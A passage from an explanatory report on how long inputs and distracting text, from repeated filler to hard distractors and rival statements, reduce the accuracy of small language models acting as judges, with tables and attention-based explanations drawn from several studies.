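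Neutral filler also did little harm to three of the other models, with 0.5, 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, but Liu reports this only up to 4,000 tokens. The exception was OLMo-2-1B (1 billion parameters). With 2,048 tokens of neutral filler, its accuracy was 0.91 and its loss was 0.57 nats, meaning that the correct code lost a little over 40% of its probability. The claim that length by itself does not lower accuracy at 32,000 tokens therefore rests on a single model.

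### What a rival statement does

Liu drew the nouns at random, so some competing statements gave a second code for the river. These rival statements caused most of the loss in accuracy. The table compares inputs of up to 2,048 tokens with and without them.

| Model | Parameters | Mean loss with no rival | Mean loss with at least one rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 0.175 | 1.812 |
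| OLMo-2-1B | 1 billion | 0.058 | 2.796 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 0.020 | 2.238 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 0.022 | 1.381 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 0.344 | 3.239 |

Accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without a rival and 0.25 to 0.52 with one or more. Liu summarizes this as a 9- to 110-fold increase in loss from a single rival, but the inputs in the right-hand column often contained several. The effect of exactly one rival is clearer in the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, where loss rose from 0.03 with no rival to 1.37 with one, 2.24 with two, and 3.45 with six or more. Statements about other nouns mattered very little. When Liu deliberately inserted up to five, their number explained less than 0.3% of the variation in loss.

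These errors differ from those of a judge that picks Curie over Röntgen, because a judge may know from its training who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, but no model can know the code of an imaginary river. As Liu describes the task, nothing marks one statement as true and the others as false, so an input with a rival has no single right answer. A model that split its probability evenly between two codes would have a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. The observed loss of 1.37 might come from a model that strongly favors one statement and is often wrong. At 32,768 tokens, the accuracy of 0.11 is low but well above the 0.02 or so expected from choosing among the codes at random, since there were about 50 rivals on average.

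The number of rivals also grew with length, and every competing input of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one. Liu's experiment therefore can't show whether thousands of similar but compatible statements would also lower a small model's accuracy. It does show that a long input can be harmless when nothing in it contradicts or resembles the evidence.

### Is masking a fair test of length?

Liu first repeated the masking experiment on 1,000 MMLU questions and got much the same result as Du and colleagues. With 30,000 masked tokens between the question and its options, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion parameters) lost 11 to 18 points of accuracy. The finding has therefore been reproduced in more than one model and by more than one laboratory, but its meaning is open to doubt.

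The secret code results give reason to doubt that length alone lowers accuracy. In the neutral and masked versions, the evidence is equally far from the question and the position numbers are the same. If distance alone caused errors, accuracy should fall in both. It fell only in the masked version, and the gap was about 46 points. Liu attributes this to training, in which the model saw long stretches of ordinary text but never such a jump in position numbers. That is plausible, but Liu didn't test it directly. The effect also varies, as masking worsened Qwen2.5-0.5B's results by only 0.1 to 0.4 nats.

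The accuracy a model loses after a long run of spaces also can't be used to estimate what it would lose after an equally long council report. Liu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on the MMLU questions without filler and with about 4,096 tokens of different fillers. It scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked filler, and 36.0% with spaces. Spaces had not caused such a drop at 2,048 tokens. Du and colleagues had chosen spaces because they carry almost no information, but thousands of them in a row are unusual input, and they lowered this model's accuracy far more than random text did.

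Neither objection refutes the evidence from the essays. They were ordinary prose, fully visible to Llama, and contained no rival answers to exam questions. With 30,000 tokens of essays, Llama lost 24.2 points. Liu tested visible neutral text on MMLU only up to about 4,000 tokens, where the loss was 1.6 points. Nobody in this exchange has compared visible neutral text with masked text on exam questions at 30,000 tokens, which would settle the matter.

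Liu's main result also comes from a single-author preprint and rests on one artificial task. That task is almost pure copying, because the question repeats the wording of the evidence up to the missing digits. Du and colleagues asked models to use the evidence after finding it. Both could be right if length does little harm to looking things up and more to reasoning.

### Finding a fact and reasoning from it

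Some results fit that explanation. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) extended inputs from 256 to 2,048 tokens with unrelated passages from the same collection. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 52.0% on questions that a single passage answers, and from 50.5% to 26.0% on questions that require combining facts from several passages. The larger GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. Neither model is small by the definition used here. The study also kept only one stretch of up to 256 tokens around each answer as evidence, which may have cut out some of the facts needed for the harder questions.

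*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) tested the effect of length by shortening the inputs of BABILong, a test in which the facts needed for an answer are scattered through long irrelevant text. Removing only irrelevant text, down to a quarter of the original length, improved the accuracy of the smaller Claude models but not the strongest. Cutting out the middle sharply lowered accuracy, because it usually deleted the answer too. The first result suggests that irrelevant text lowers accuracy in reasoning tasks, at least for weaker models, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the amount of text and how much from its content.

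However, accuracy can fall on longer inputs even when a question only requires looking up a fact. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), models answered questions from a list of logical facts and rules. On questions that needed no deduction, accuracy was 99% with a typical input of 133 tokens and 85.5% with one of about 2,600. A first analysis attributed most of the models' errors to length and hardly any to the number of deductive steps. When the researchers held the length of each problem's context fixed, both length and the number of steps had a clear effect. Facts and rules resemble one another more than random words do, so the longer inputs may also have contained more statements that the models could confuse with the relevant ones.

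Small models can also become much less accurate at lookups when the added text is ordinary prose. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions whose answers appear word for word in a passage. The model gave the exact answer 51.5% of the time with only that passage, and 22.0% of the time with 19 hard distractors added, for a total of about 1,500 tokens. Replacing 15 of the 19 with less relevant passages of the same length raised the rate to only 26.5%. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, fell from 52.5% to 24.5% with the hard distractors and rose to 30.5% after the replacement.

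Repantis and colleagues emphasize the recovery, which they take as evidence of competition at a fixed length. But most of the loss remained after the replacement. Length may explain some of the remaining loss, and so may the four remaining hard distractors. Another of their results counts against length as an explanation. With passages of 80 words instead of 50, Qwen's score started lower and fell only from 31.0% to 29.5%, even though the full input was longer.

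### Small models and long irrelevant text

Newer tests of small models on mathematics suggest that much of the loss in accuracy depends on where the problem appears in the text. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed intact GSM8K problems at different positions within added text. Qwen2.5-7B solved 92% of the problems when no text was added. When the problem came at the end, after worked solutions to other problems, the model solved 90% at 8,000 tokens, 86% at 32,000 and 94% at 64,000. Each figure comes from only 50 problems, so these differences could be due to chance.

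The same model did much worse with the problem in the middle than at the end, even when the text around it was encyclopedia and news prose. The difference was 4 points at 8,000 tokens, 29 at 32,000 and 30 at 64,000, so length clearly matters here, but only in combination with position. Three of the other four models in that part of the study changed by no more than 4 points at any length.

This agrees with what Du and colleagues found when they put the evidence next to the question, and it suggests that putting a judge's whole task at the end of the prompt can help. However, when Zhang and colleagues tried multiple-choice science questions, the end position did not always prevent a drop in accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B scored 90% on the questions alone and 72% when they followed 8,000 tokens of worked mathematics solutions. The format of the filler may have confused the model, since those solutions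 end in numbers and the science questions call for a letter.

Length can also change how much a model reasons. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long extracts from Shakespeare's plays before mathematics problems. Four versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo-3-7B lost between 1.4 and 3.1 percentage points of accuracy. The fully trained reasoning version fell from 95.2% to 93.2%, and its average reasoning length fell from 3,664 tokens to 2,859. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with about 120 billion parameters, lost much more on a harder set of science questions, falling from 78.3% to 57.6%.

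Most of the missing reasoning would have come after the model found a first answer, when it normally checks its work. To find out whether the added text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B (32 billion parameters), removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model continue from there. It ended its reasoning within 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text in the prompt. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the difference must come from the prompt. A judge that checks itself less after a long transcript could miss errors it would catch in a short one, even if it found all the evidence.

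*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) is the closest of these studies to actual judging. Models checked claims against inputs of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens that contained the evidence. Accuracy generally fell as the inputs grew, but not steadily. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, dipped at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. Extrapolating from the two shortest lengths would have underestimated its accuracy at 8,000 tokens, so a test of length needs several lengths, including the one at which the judge will work.

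## Which kinds of irrelevant text do the most harm?

Adding one sentence barely changes the length of a problem, so if accuracy falls, the sentence's content is the likely cause. Shi and colleagues started with 100 school arithmetic problems that language models of the time could solve. They made 58,052 altered versions by varying the irrelevant sentence added to each problem, and tested 4,000 of them. Codex, a now-obsolete OpenAI model, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones when it reasoned step by step.

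Irrelevant sentences did more harm when they more closely resembled the problem. Codex solved 80.7% of the problems when the added sentence was on a different topic, such as someone's shoe size, and 63.1% when it was on the same topic. It also did worse when the sentence mentioned a relative or neighbor of someone in the problem (68.3%) than when it introduced a new name (76.6%). In one problem, an $8 bar of soap lasts Maria two months, so the correct answer for her yearly spending on soap is $48. When the problem also mentioned that her neighbor buys shampoo every ten months, Codex applied the ten months to Maria's soap in one version of the prompt and answered $960.

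Only 6 of the 100 problems were answered correctly in every altered version. This count makes performance look worse than it was, because each problem had about 40 versions and one mistake was enough to fail it.

### Adding more distractors

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a set of problems called GSM-DC to measure how the harm grows as distractors accumulate, which a test with one irrelevant sentence can't show. A program first draws a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow means that one quantity depends on another. It picks a path of arrows that leads to the answer, and the number of steps on the path sets the difficulty. Then it attaches more quantities as distractors. Arrows may run from the path to a distractor but never back, so the distractors can't change the answer. Finally, the program turns the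 graph into sentences and shuffles them.

In one GSM-DC example, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The question is how many Meat Markets the Arts Campus has. The Science Park has 4 Zion Markets, so the Arts Campus has 16 Meat Markets. (GSM-DC keeps only the remainder after division by 5, to avoid large numbers, so the final answer is 1.) One distractor gives the number of T&T Supermarkets on the Engineering Campus, which is irrelevant to the answer. Another defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets as the sum of all three quantities in the solution, and is harder to dismiss because it mentions everything the model needs.

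Yang and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 15 distractors and 2 to 5 reasoning steps, using 100 problems for each combination. The program has the correct path for each problem, so it can check every step of the model's reasoning, and a solution counts as correct only if all the steps are right. All six models did worse with more distractors, including Llama models with 1 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Accuracy on the final answer alone stayed higher, which matters for evaluators because usually only their verdict counts.

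Yang and colleagues describe the growth in errors with a power law,

*E* ∝ *m*<sup>δ</sup>

where *E* is the error rate, *m* the number of distractors, and δ a number that reflects how sensitive the model is to them. For Grok-3-Beta, they put δ at about 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step problems, so distractors would do more harm when the reasoning is longer. The second exponent is hard to reconcile with the accuracies, however. It implies that the error rate should almost quadruple between one distractor and fifteen, but on five-step problems it rose from 57% to 81%. The formula is at best a rough description.

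The clearest figures for a small model come from another of their experiments, in which they trained Llama-3.2-1B (1 billion parameters) on 30,000 problems without distractors. On new problems of up to 15 steps, it solved 82.0% without distractors and 35.9% with them. The training probably exaggerated the effect, since the model had only seen problems in which every sentence mattered. Some of the errors were arithmetic mistakes, as the model chose the right quantities in 41.3% of the problems with distractors but miscalculated in some of those.

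Adding distractors also makes the problem longer, but the studies in the previous section found that length had little effect at a few hundred tokens. The content of the sentences is therefore the better explanation.

### Filler, random passages and hard distractors

Length becomes a more serious rival explanation in inputs of many thousands of tokens. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, dealt with it by keeping the length fixed and changing only what filled the space. Each of their inputs has a question, a passage that contains the answer, and enough distractors to reach a total of between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. They used three kinds of distractor:

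- **Repeated filler:** the same few words over and over, beginning "The grass is green. The sky is blue."
- **Random passages:** extracts from Wikipedia articles chosen without regard to the question.
- **Hard distractors:** Wikipedia passages that a keyword search returned for the question, after GPT-4o-mini had removed any that contained the answer.

In the Nobel example, these would be one sentence about drainage repeated for pages, an article on Norwegian Americans, and a passage about Maria Goeppert Mayer.

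The questions came from four existing collections. Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA mostly ask for a single fact, while HotpotQA requires combining several. Gao and colleagues drew 200 questions for each setting and shuffled the passages so the answer had no fixed position. GPT-4o-mini graded the replies. It received only the passage with the answer, so the distractors could not mislead it too. A manual check of 400 of its verdicts found 17 correct replies graded as wrong.

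The table shows accuracy at 32,000 tokens, the length of an average DebateBench transcript, when the distractors are all of one kind. Each figure is the average over the four collections.

| Model | Parameters | Repeated filler | Random passages | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 68.8% | 31.4% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 80.0% | 73.4% | 53.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 89.5% | 85.1% | 76.3% |
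| Qwen3-Next-80B | 80 billion | 94.6% | 91.9% | 83.5% |

All four models did best with repeated filler and worst with hard distractors, but they differed in which kind of text caused most of the loss. Llama-3.2-1B lost 37 points when random passages replaced the filler and only 5 more when hard distractors replaced the random passages. A model this small apparently has trouble with ordinary prose on any subject. Qwen2.5-7B did fairly well with random passages but lost 20 points to hard distractors.

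The harm also depends on the type of question. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.0% with repeated filler, 60.5% with random passages and 58.0% with hard distractors, so random passages did almost as much harm as hard distractors. On PopQA, random passages did no harm. Unrelated text may therefore make a judge less accurate when it has to combine evidence from several places, but not when it only has to look up one fact.

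These results also show that an experimenter who measures the effect of length with repeated filler will find less harm than the same amount of ordinary text would do.

### How few hard distractors are enough?

Gao and colleagues were mainly interested in mixtures. Starting from an input with no hard distractors, they replaced a growing share of the filler with hard distractors until none of the filler remained. If each one did equal harm, accuracy would fall in a straight line. To measure how far the results depart from that, they define the drop ratio:

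drop ratio = (*A*<sub>0</sub> − *A*<sub>10</sub>) / (*A*<sub>0</sub> − *A*<sub>100</sub>)

Here *A*<sub>0</sub>, *A*<sub>10</sub> and *A*<sub>100</sub> are the accuracies when 0%, 10% and 100% of the distractors are hard. If accuracy fell linearly as the share of hard distractors rose, the value would be 0.1, because the first tenth of the hard distractors would cause a tenth of the total drop in accuracy.

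On Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.0% with no hard distractors, 45.5% with a tenth and 32.5% with nothing else. Its drop ratio is 22.5/35.5, or 0.63. (In their discussion, Gao and colleagues give this model a ratio of 0.58, but their detailed results yield that number for Llama-3.1-8B.) Averaged over the four collections, the results at 128,000 tokens are as follows:

| Model | No hard distractors | 10% hard | 100% hard | Drop ratio |
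|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.1% | 33.4% | 24.4% | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.9% | 42.1% | 27.8% | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3% | 70.5% | 65.6% | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 94.8% | 87.5% | 78.4% | 0.44 |

In the three small models, at least 70% of the loss came with the first tenth of the hard distractors. The 80-billion-parameter model lost less in total and lost it more gradually, with the first tenth accounting for between 22% of the loss (on PopQA) and 67% (on HotpotQA). Size doesn't fully explain the losses, since Qwen2.5-7B lost 48 points and Llama-3.1-8B, which is only slightly larger, lost 21.

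The study's title compares hard distractors to ink that clouds a whole glass of water with its first drop. The comparison is a little misleading for an input of 128,000 tokens. Each passage has 100 to 150 tokens, so the input holds about a thousand of them, and the first tenth is roughly a hundred passages, far more than most retrieval systems would supply. With 1% hard distractors, or about ten passages, Llama-3.2-1B lost 19 points on average and Qwen2.5-7B lost 13, while Llama-3.1-8B and the 80-billion-parameter model each lost fewer than 4.

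The early drop is also less pronounced in short inputs. At 4,000 tokens, where a tenth of the distractors is only about three passages, the average ratios for the four models are between 0.29 and 0.42.

The drop ratio has a weakness as a measure, which is that it becomes meaningless when the total loss is small. When Gao and colleagues mixed hard distractors with random passages instead of filler, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA went from 49.0% to 43.5% and then back up to 48.0%, for a ratio of 5.5. With 200 questions per setting, changes of a few points on a single collection could easily be chance. The averages are more reliable, and they suggest that removing half of the hard distractors from a long input would help a small model very little. (The next section gives an explanation based on attention, and a later one covers what happened when Gao and colleagues tried removing them.)

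### Statements that almost answer the question

A keyword search returns passages that share words with the question, but many of these are easy to rule out. Chroma wrote its distractors by hand to be much closer to a correct answer. One of its tests has a question about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the evidence is a sentence about writing every week. The four distractors are about the best advice from a college professor, the worst advice from the classmate, the best advice from a high school classmate, and advice from the college classmate that the narrator no longer considers the best. Each contains a different tip and is wrong because one detail doesn't match the question.

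A comparable distractor in the Nobel example would be the true statement that Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in physics in 1903. It names the wrong option, the right prize and a plausible date, and only the word "first" in the question rules it out.

Chroma hid the evidence in long collections of essays or research papers and added none, one, or all four of its distractors. It repeated the test at eight input lengths and with the evidence in 11 positions. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew with input length. The four were not equally harmful. In one test set-up, two of them accounted for an especially large share of the wrong answers, so the number of distractors alone doesn't predict the harm.

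The 18 models also made different kinds of mistakes. Claude models more often replied that they could not find an answer, whereas GPT models tended to give a wrong one confidently. For a judge, this difference could disappear if the prompt allows only "Correct" or "Incorrect", because a cautious model then cannot decline to answer. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer versions may behave differently.

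Chroma has a commercial interest in this result, and it used only one question with four distractors for each of its two subjects, which is a narrow basis for comparing distractors. But its main result agrees with that of Gao and colleagues, who had no product to sell and tested thousands of questions. Both found that related text does harm, and more so in long inputs.

### Does it matter if the text is false?

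All the distractors so far could be true. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, compared true statements with false ones. They gave GPT-2 XL and four Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters a short piece of text followed by a question, and measured how the text changed the scores of possible next words. For a question about the color of a mango on the inside, they used four kinds of text:

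| Kind of text | Example | Word it may promote |
|---|---|---|
| Random | "Promotion" | Promotion |
| Irrelevant | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Ottawa |
| Related | "On the inside, bananas are white." | white |
| Counterfactual | "On the inside, bananas are green." | green |

Every kind of text raised the score of the word it contained, even a random word unrelated to the question. Niu and colleagues call this contextual entrainment. The probability of the distracting word typically started between 0.001% and 0.1% and grew by a factor of 10 to 100.

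False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. For example, before a question about which continent Greece is in, "Japan is in Africa" should promote "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" promotes "Asia". This held on average across many kinds of fact, from currencies to company headquarters. This is worrying for anyone who wants a small model to judge a debate in which one side is wrong, although the false statements here were about a different subject from the question.

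Distracting text can make a wrong word much more probable without changing the answer. On questions about capital cities, it moved the wrong capital from an average rank of 1,757th among possible next words to about 38th in Llama-3.1-8B, but the right capital still ranked first. Based on the average difference in scores, the right capital was about 47,000 times as probable as the wrong one without the text and about 2,200 times as probable with it. For the inside color of a fruit, the right word was only about 2.6 times as probable as the distracting one. Distracting text is therefore most likely to change an answer when the right one starts out only slightly more probable. This may be the case more often for small judges than for large ones, because small judges have less knowledge.

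Related text sometimes helped. Llama-3.1-8B initially completed a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina with words like "love" and "football". After a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia, its top completions were about Spanish. The added sentence made clear that the answer should be a language, without naming Spanish. A judge's prompt normally lists the options or describes the task already, so judges probably have less to gain from related text. Random and irrelevant text slightly lowered the score of the right word in every model except Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the only instruction-tuned Llama-3 model in the study. That exception is encouraging because judges are usually instruction-tuned, but it is only one model.

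Niu and colleagues deliberately avoided contradictions. They might follow a false claim about Germany's capital with a question about Nigeria's, but not a question about Germany's. Their results therefore don't cover rival statements, which caused most of the loss in Liu's experiment with secret codes.

From least to most harmful, the kinds of irrelevant text are therefore repeated filler, random passages, hard distractors and rival statements. The order of the first three is well supported, because Gao and colleagues tested them with the same questions at the same length. The position of rival statements is less certain, because it depends on Liu's artificial task and none of these studies compared rival statements with hard distractors in the same model on ordinary questions.

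### From answering questions to judging answers

All of these experiments asked a model to answer a question. Applying their results to a judge assumes that the judge has to find and use the same evidence to reach its verdict. This is reasonable if the judge has to check a claim against a set of documents, but doubtful if the prompt includes a reference answer, as in the main tests by Laddha and colleagues, because the judge can then compare two short answers and ignore the documents.

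A distractor also has to favor a verdict that the judge can return. A passage about Maria Goeppert Mayer might lead a model to name her when it can write anything, but a judge choosing between Röntgen and Curie can't pick her, so the passage should do less harm in judging than in answering. Distractors may do more harm in judging when the judge checks the output of a retrieval system. If a distractor misled the system into a wrong answer, the judge reads that answer together with the passage that seems to support it.

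The percentages don't apply directly to judging either, since lucky guesses are rare on open questions but common when a judge has only two options. Suppose a judge failed as often as Qwen2.5-7B did at 128,000 tokens and guessed evenly between the two options whenever it failed. Its accuracy would fall from 87.9% to 71.1%, compared with Qwen2.5-7B's fall from 75.9% to 42.1% in answering. The judge's loss would be half as large, even though the distractors affected just as many questions.

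## How does distracting text change the model's attention?

Qwen2.5-1.5B could find a secret code in 32,000 tokens of meaningless text, but a single competing statement in a much shorter input made it unreliable. The way a language model divides its attention could explain both results. The model spreads a fixed amount of attention across the whole input, so the evidence gets less when other text draws some of it, and some text draws far more than the rest.

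### From scores to shares

For every token in the input, the model computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The query encodes what kind of information from earlier in the text would help at this point. The key encodes what kind of information the token carries, and the value encodes the information itself. To score an earlier token against the current one, the model multiplies the current token's query by the earlier token's key, entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the square root of the number of entries. If a judge has just processed a question about who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, the tokens in a sentence about Röntgen's prize should score high and those in the council minutes low.

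A function called the softmax then turns the scores into shares. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 give 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so their shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same shares. Each point of difference multiplies the ratio between two shares by about 2.7, so a difference of 12 points makes one share more than 160,000 times the other.

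Finally, the model adds up the tokens' values, each multiplied by its share, and passes the sum on for further processing. The share that falls on a given stretch of text is its attention mass. Liu writes the attention mass on the evidence as

*a*∗ = *e*<sup>*s*∗</sup> / (*e*<sup>*s*∗</sup> + Σ *e*<sup>*s*<sub>*j*</sub></sup>)

where *s*∗ is the score of the evidence, and the sum runs over the scores *s*<sub>*j*</sub> of all the other tokens.

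Each layer of a model does this calculation several times in parallel, using separate attention heads that each compute queries, keys and values in their own way. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, with 32 in each of its 32 layers. No single figure therefore describes how much attention a model gives the evidence, and researchers have to choose which heads to measure.

### Three rivals against 32,000 tokens

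Suppose an input has one evidence token and 32,000 filler tokens that each score 12 points below it. Dividing every term in the formula by *e*<sup>*s*∗</sup> makes the evidence count as 1 and each filler token as *e*<sup>−12</sup>, or about 0.000006. The filler tokens then total 0.197, so the attention mass on the evidence is 1/1.197, or about 0.84.

If the context also contains three tokens that score as high as the evidence, such as three mentions of Curie in sentences worded like the one about Röntgen, each counts as 1. The attention mass on the evidence then falls to 1/4.197, or about 0.24. It would take roughly 490,000 more tokens of filler to reduce it that much.

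Without the rivals, but with filler that scores only 8 points below the evidence, each filler token has *e*<sup>−8</sup>, or about 0.0003, times the weight of the evidence, and 32,000 of them add up to 10.7 times its weight. The evidence then gets 1/11.7 of the attention mass, or about 0.09, even though every filler token scores far below it. A model whose queries and keys match less precisely would have smaller gaps between scores, so long irrelevant text could harm it more than a better model. The gap of 8 is an invented example, not a measurement of small models.

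### Why the first hard distractors cost the most

When Gao and colleagues gradually replaced filler with hard distractors, the first tenth caused most of the loss in accuracy. They derive this pattern from the softmax. Suppose an input contains *T* tokens of distractors, of which a share *p* belongs to hard distractors and the rest to weaker ones, such as repeated filler. Let *g*<sub>w</sub> be the average gap between the score of the evidence and that of a weak distractor token, and *g*<sub>h</sub> the same gap for hard distractors. The input also has *T*<sub>o</sub> other tokens, for the question and the instructions, with an average gap of *g*<sub>o</sub>. If the evidence counts as 1, the total weights are:

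- *w* = *T* × *e*<sup>−*g*<sub>w</sub></sup>, the weight of the distractors if all of them were weak
- *h* = *T* × *e*<sup>−*g*<sub>h</sub></sup>, their weight if all of them were hard
- *o* = *T*<sub>o</sub> × *e*<sup>−*g*<sub>o</sub></sup>, the weight of the question and instructions

The attention mass on the evidence is therefore

*a*∗(*p*) = 1 / (1 + (1 − *p*)*w* + *ph* + *o*)

Hard distractors have smaller gaps, so *h* is larger than *w*, and the denominator grows as *p* rises. It grows by the same amount for every hard distractor added. The attention mass does not fall by the same amount each time, however, because it is 1 divided by that denominator. If the denominator grows from 2 to 12, the mass falls from 0.50 to 0.08. If it grows by another 10, the mass falls only from 0.08 to 0.05. In general, the slope of the curve is

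−(*h* − *w*) / (1 + (1 − *p*)*w* + *ph* + *o*)<sup>2</sup>

which is steepest at *p* = 0, where the denominator is smallest.

How strongly the curve bends depends on the difference between the two gaps, which Gao and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier research had found that about 1 to 2% of a model's attention heads retrieve relevant information from the input. Gao and colleagues used 50 questions to identify these heads by how highly they scored the passage containing the answer, then measured the gaps on 150 other questions. The evidence scored about 7 to 10 points above repeated filler but only about 2 to 3 points above hard distractors. The average difference between the gaps was 5.83. Since *e*<sup>5.83</sup> is about 340, one token of a hard distractor weighs as much as about 340 tokens of filler. If a tenth of the distractors are hard, their weight is 0.1 × 340 = 34, against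 0.9 for the filler, so they make up about 97% of the distractors' total weight.

The formula is flawed because it counts the evidence as a single token, although the passages in the experiment had 100 to 150 tokens each. Gao and colleagues justify this by noting that the evidence is short compared with the distractors, but many evidence tokens together still receive more attention than one. The table shows how much this changes the result with 128,000 distractor tokens. It uses gaps of 8.33 and 2.5, which fall within the measured ranges, and leaves out the question and instructions.

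| Share of hard distractors | Attention mass, evidence counted as 1 token | Attention mass, evidence of 125 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% | 80% |
| 1% | 0.73% | 48% |
| 10% | 0.093% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.019% | 2.3% |
| 100% | 0.0095% | 1.2% |

The values in the middle and right-hand columns differ enormously, but they fall in a similar pattern. The first tenth of the hard distractors accounts for 97% of the fall in the middle column and 88% in the right-hand one. The explanation for the early drop therefore still holds after the correction.

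Accuracy doesn't necessarily fall as much as attention, though. In the right-hand column, a 1% share of hard distractors reduces the attention mass on the evidence from 80% to 48%. With the same share, Llama-3.1-8B lost fewer than 4 points of accuracy. Either the model can lose much of this attention before it starts to make mistakes, or the formula exaggerates the early loss of attention.

The difference between the gaps also fell, from 8.0 when 1% of the distractors were hard to 4.1 when 90% were. A hard token therefore weighed almost 3,000 times as much as a filler token in the first case and about 60 times as much in the second. Gao and colleagues see this as further support, because the first hard distractors have the greatest advantage over the filler. But the gap between evidence and hard distractors stayed at about 2 to 3 points throughout, so most of the change must have come from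 the filler, which scored closer to the evidence as it became scarcer.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the average difference between the gaps was 6.52, which gives a hard token about 680 times the weight of a filler token. The first tenth of the hard distractors caused about the same share of the total accuracy loss in both models, though by the formula that share should have been larger in the smaller model.

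Averaging can also understate the effect of high-scoring tokens. If two tokens in a passage have scores of 0 and 6, their average is 3, and the formula gives them a combined weight of 2 × *e*<sup>3</sup>, or about 40. Their true combined weight is 1 + *e*<sup>6</sup>, or about 404, nearly all of it from the second token. A mostly harmless passage could still contain a name or date that takes a lot of attention from the evidence.

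### The strongest of many distractors

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory on these highest scores instead of the averages. If distractor scores vary at random, a longer input is more likely to contain an exceptionally high one, just as the tallest person in a town is usually taller than the tallest person in a street. A longer input doesn't raise the evidence's score in this way.

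Their theorem assumes that the distractor scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In its simplest form, these scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evidence can score at most *m*, and the model can do no better than chance unless the attention mass on the evidence is at least *r*. With *N* distractors and a chance accuracy of *c*,

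accuracy ≤ *c* + (1 − *c*) × Φ(*t*)<sup>*N*</sup>, where *t* = *m* + log((1 − *r*)/*r*)

Here Φ(*t*) is the probability that a single distractor scores no higher than *t*. One distractor scoring above *t* pushes the attention mass on the evidence below *r*. For the evidence to keep an attention mass of at least *r*, all *N* distractors must therefore score no higher than *t*, and the probability of that is Φ(*t*) raised to the power *N*.

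Suppose the model needs an attention mass of one half and the evidence scores 3 standard deviations above the average distractor. Then *t* is also 3, and a single distractor has only a 0.13% chance of scoring higher. But the chance that no distractor scores higher is 87% with 100 distractors, 26% with 1,000, and almost zero with 10,000. The best possible accuracy for a judge with two options would then be 94%, 63%, and 50%, respectively.

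To maintain its accuracy, the model would need the evidence to have a lead that grows roughly as √(2 log *N*), where *N* is the number of distractors. This value grows slowly, from 3.0 for 100 distractors to 3.7 for 1,000 and 4.3 for 10,000, so a modest improvement in matching could make up for much more text.

Ghaffari and colleagues define *N* as the number of "effective" distractors, those with a real chance of scoring close to the evidence, rather than the length of the input. This fits the finding that pages of filler can be harmless, but it also makes the theory hard to refute. If accuracy doesn't fall with a longer input, one can always conclude that the number of effective distractors didn't grow.

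They tested the assumptions on two small models, Gemma-3-4B (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3-8B (8 billion). Each input contained one sentence with a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 distractor sentences. For each attention head, they added up the attention each distractor received from the final token, took the logarithm, and expressed it in standard units. The table compares the highest value, averaged over all trials and heads, with √(2 log *N*).

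| Distractor sentences | Predicted highest value | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.45 | 2.31 | 2.29 |
| 50 | 2.80 | 4.18 | 2.63 |
| 100 | 3.04 | 3.02 | 2.96 |

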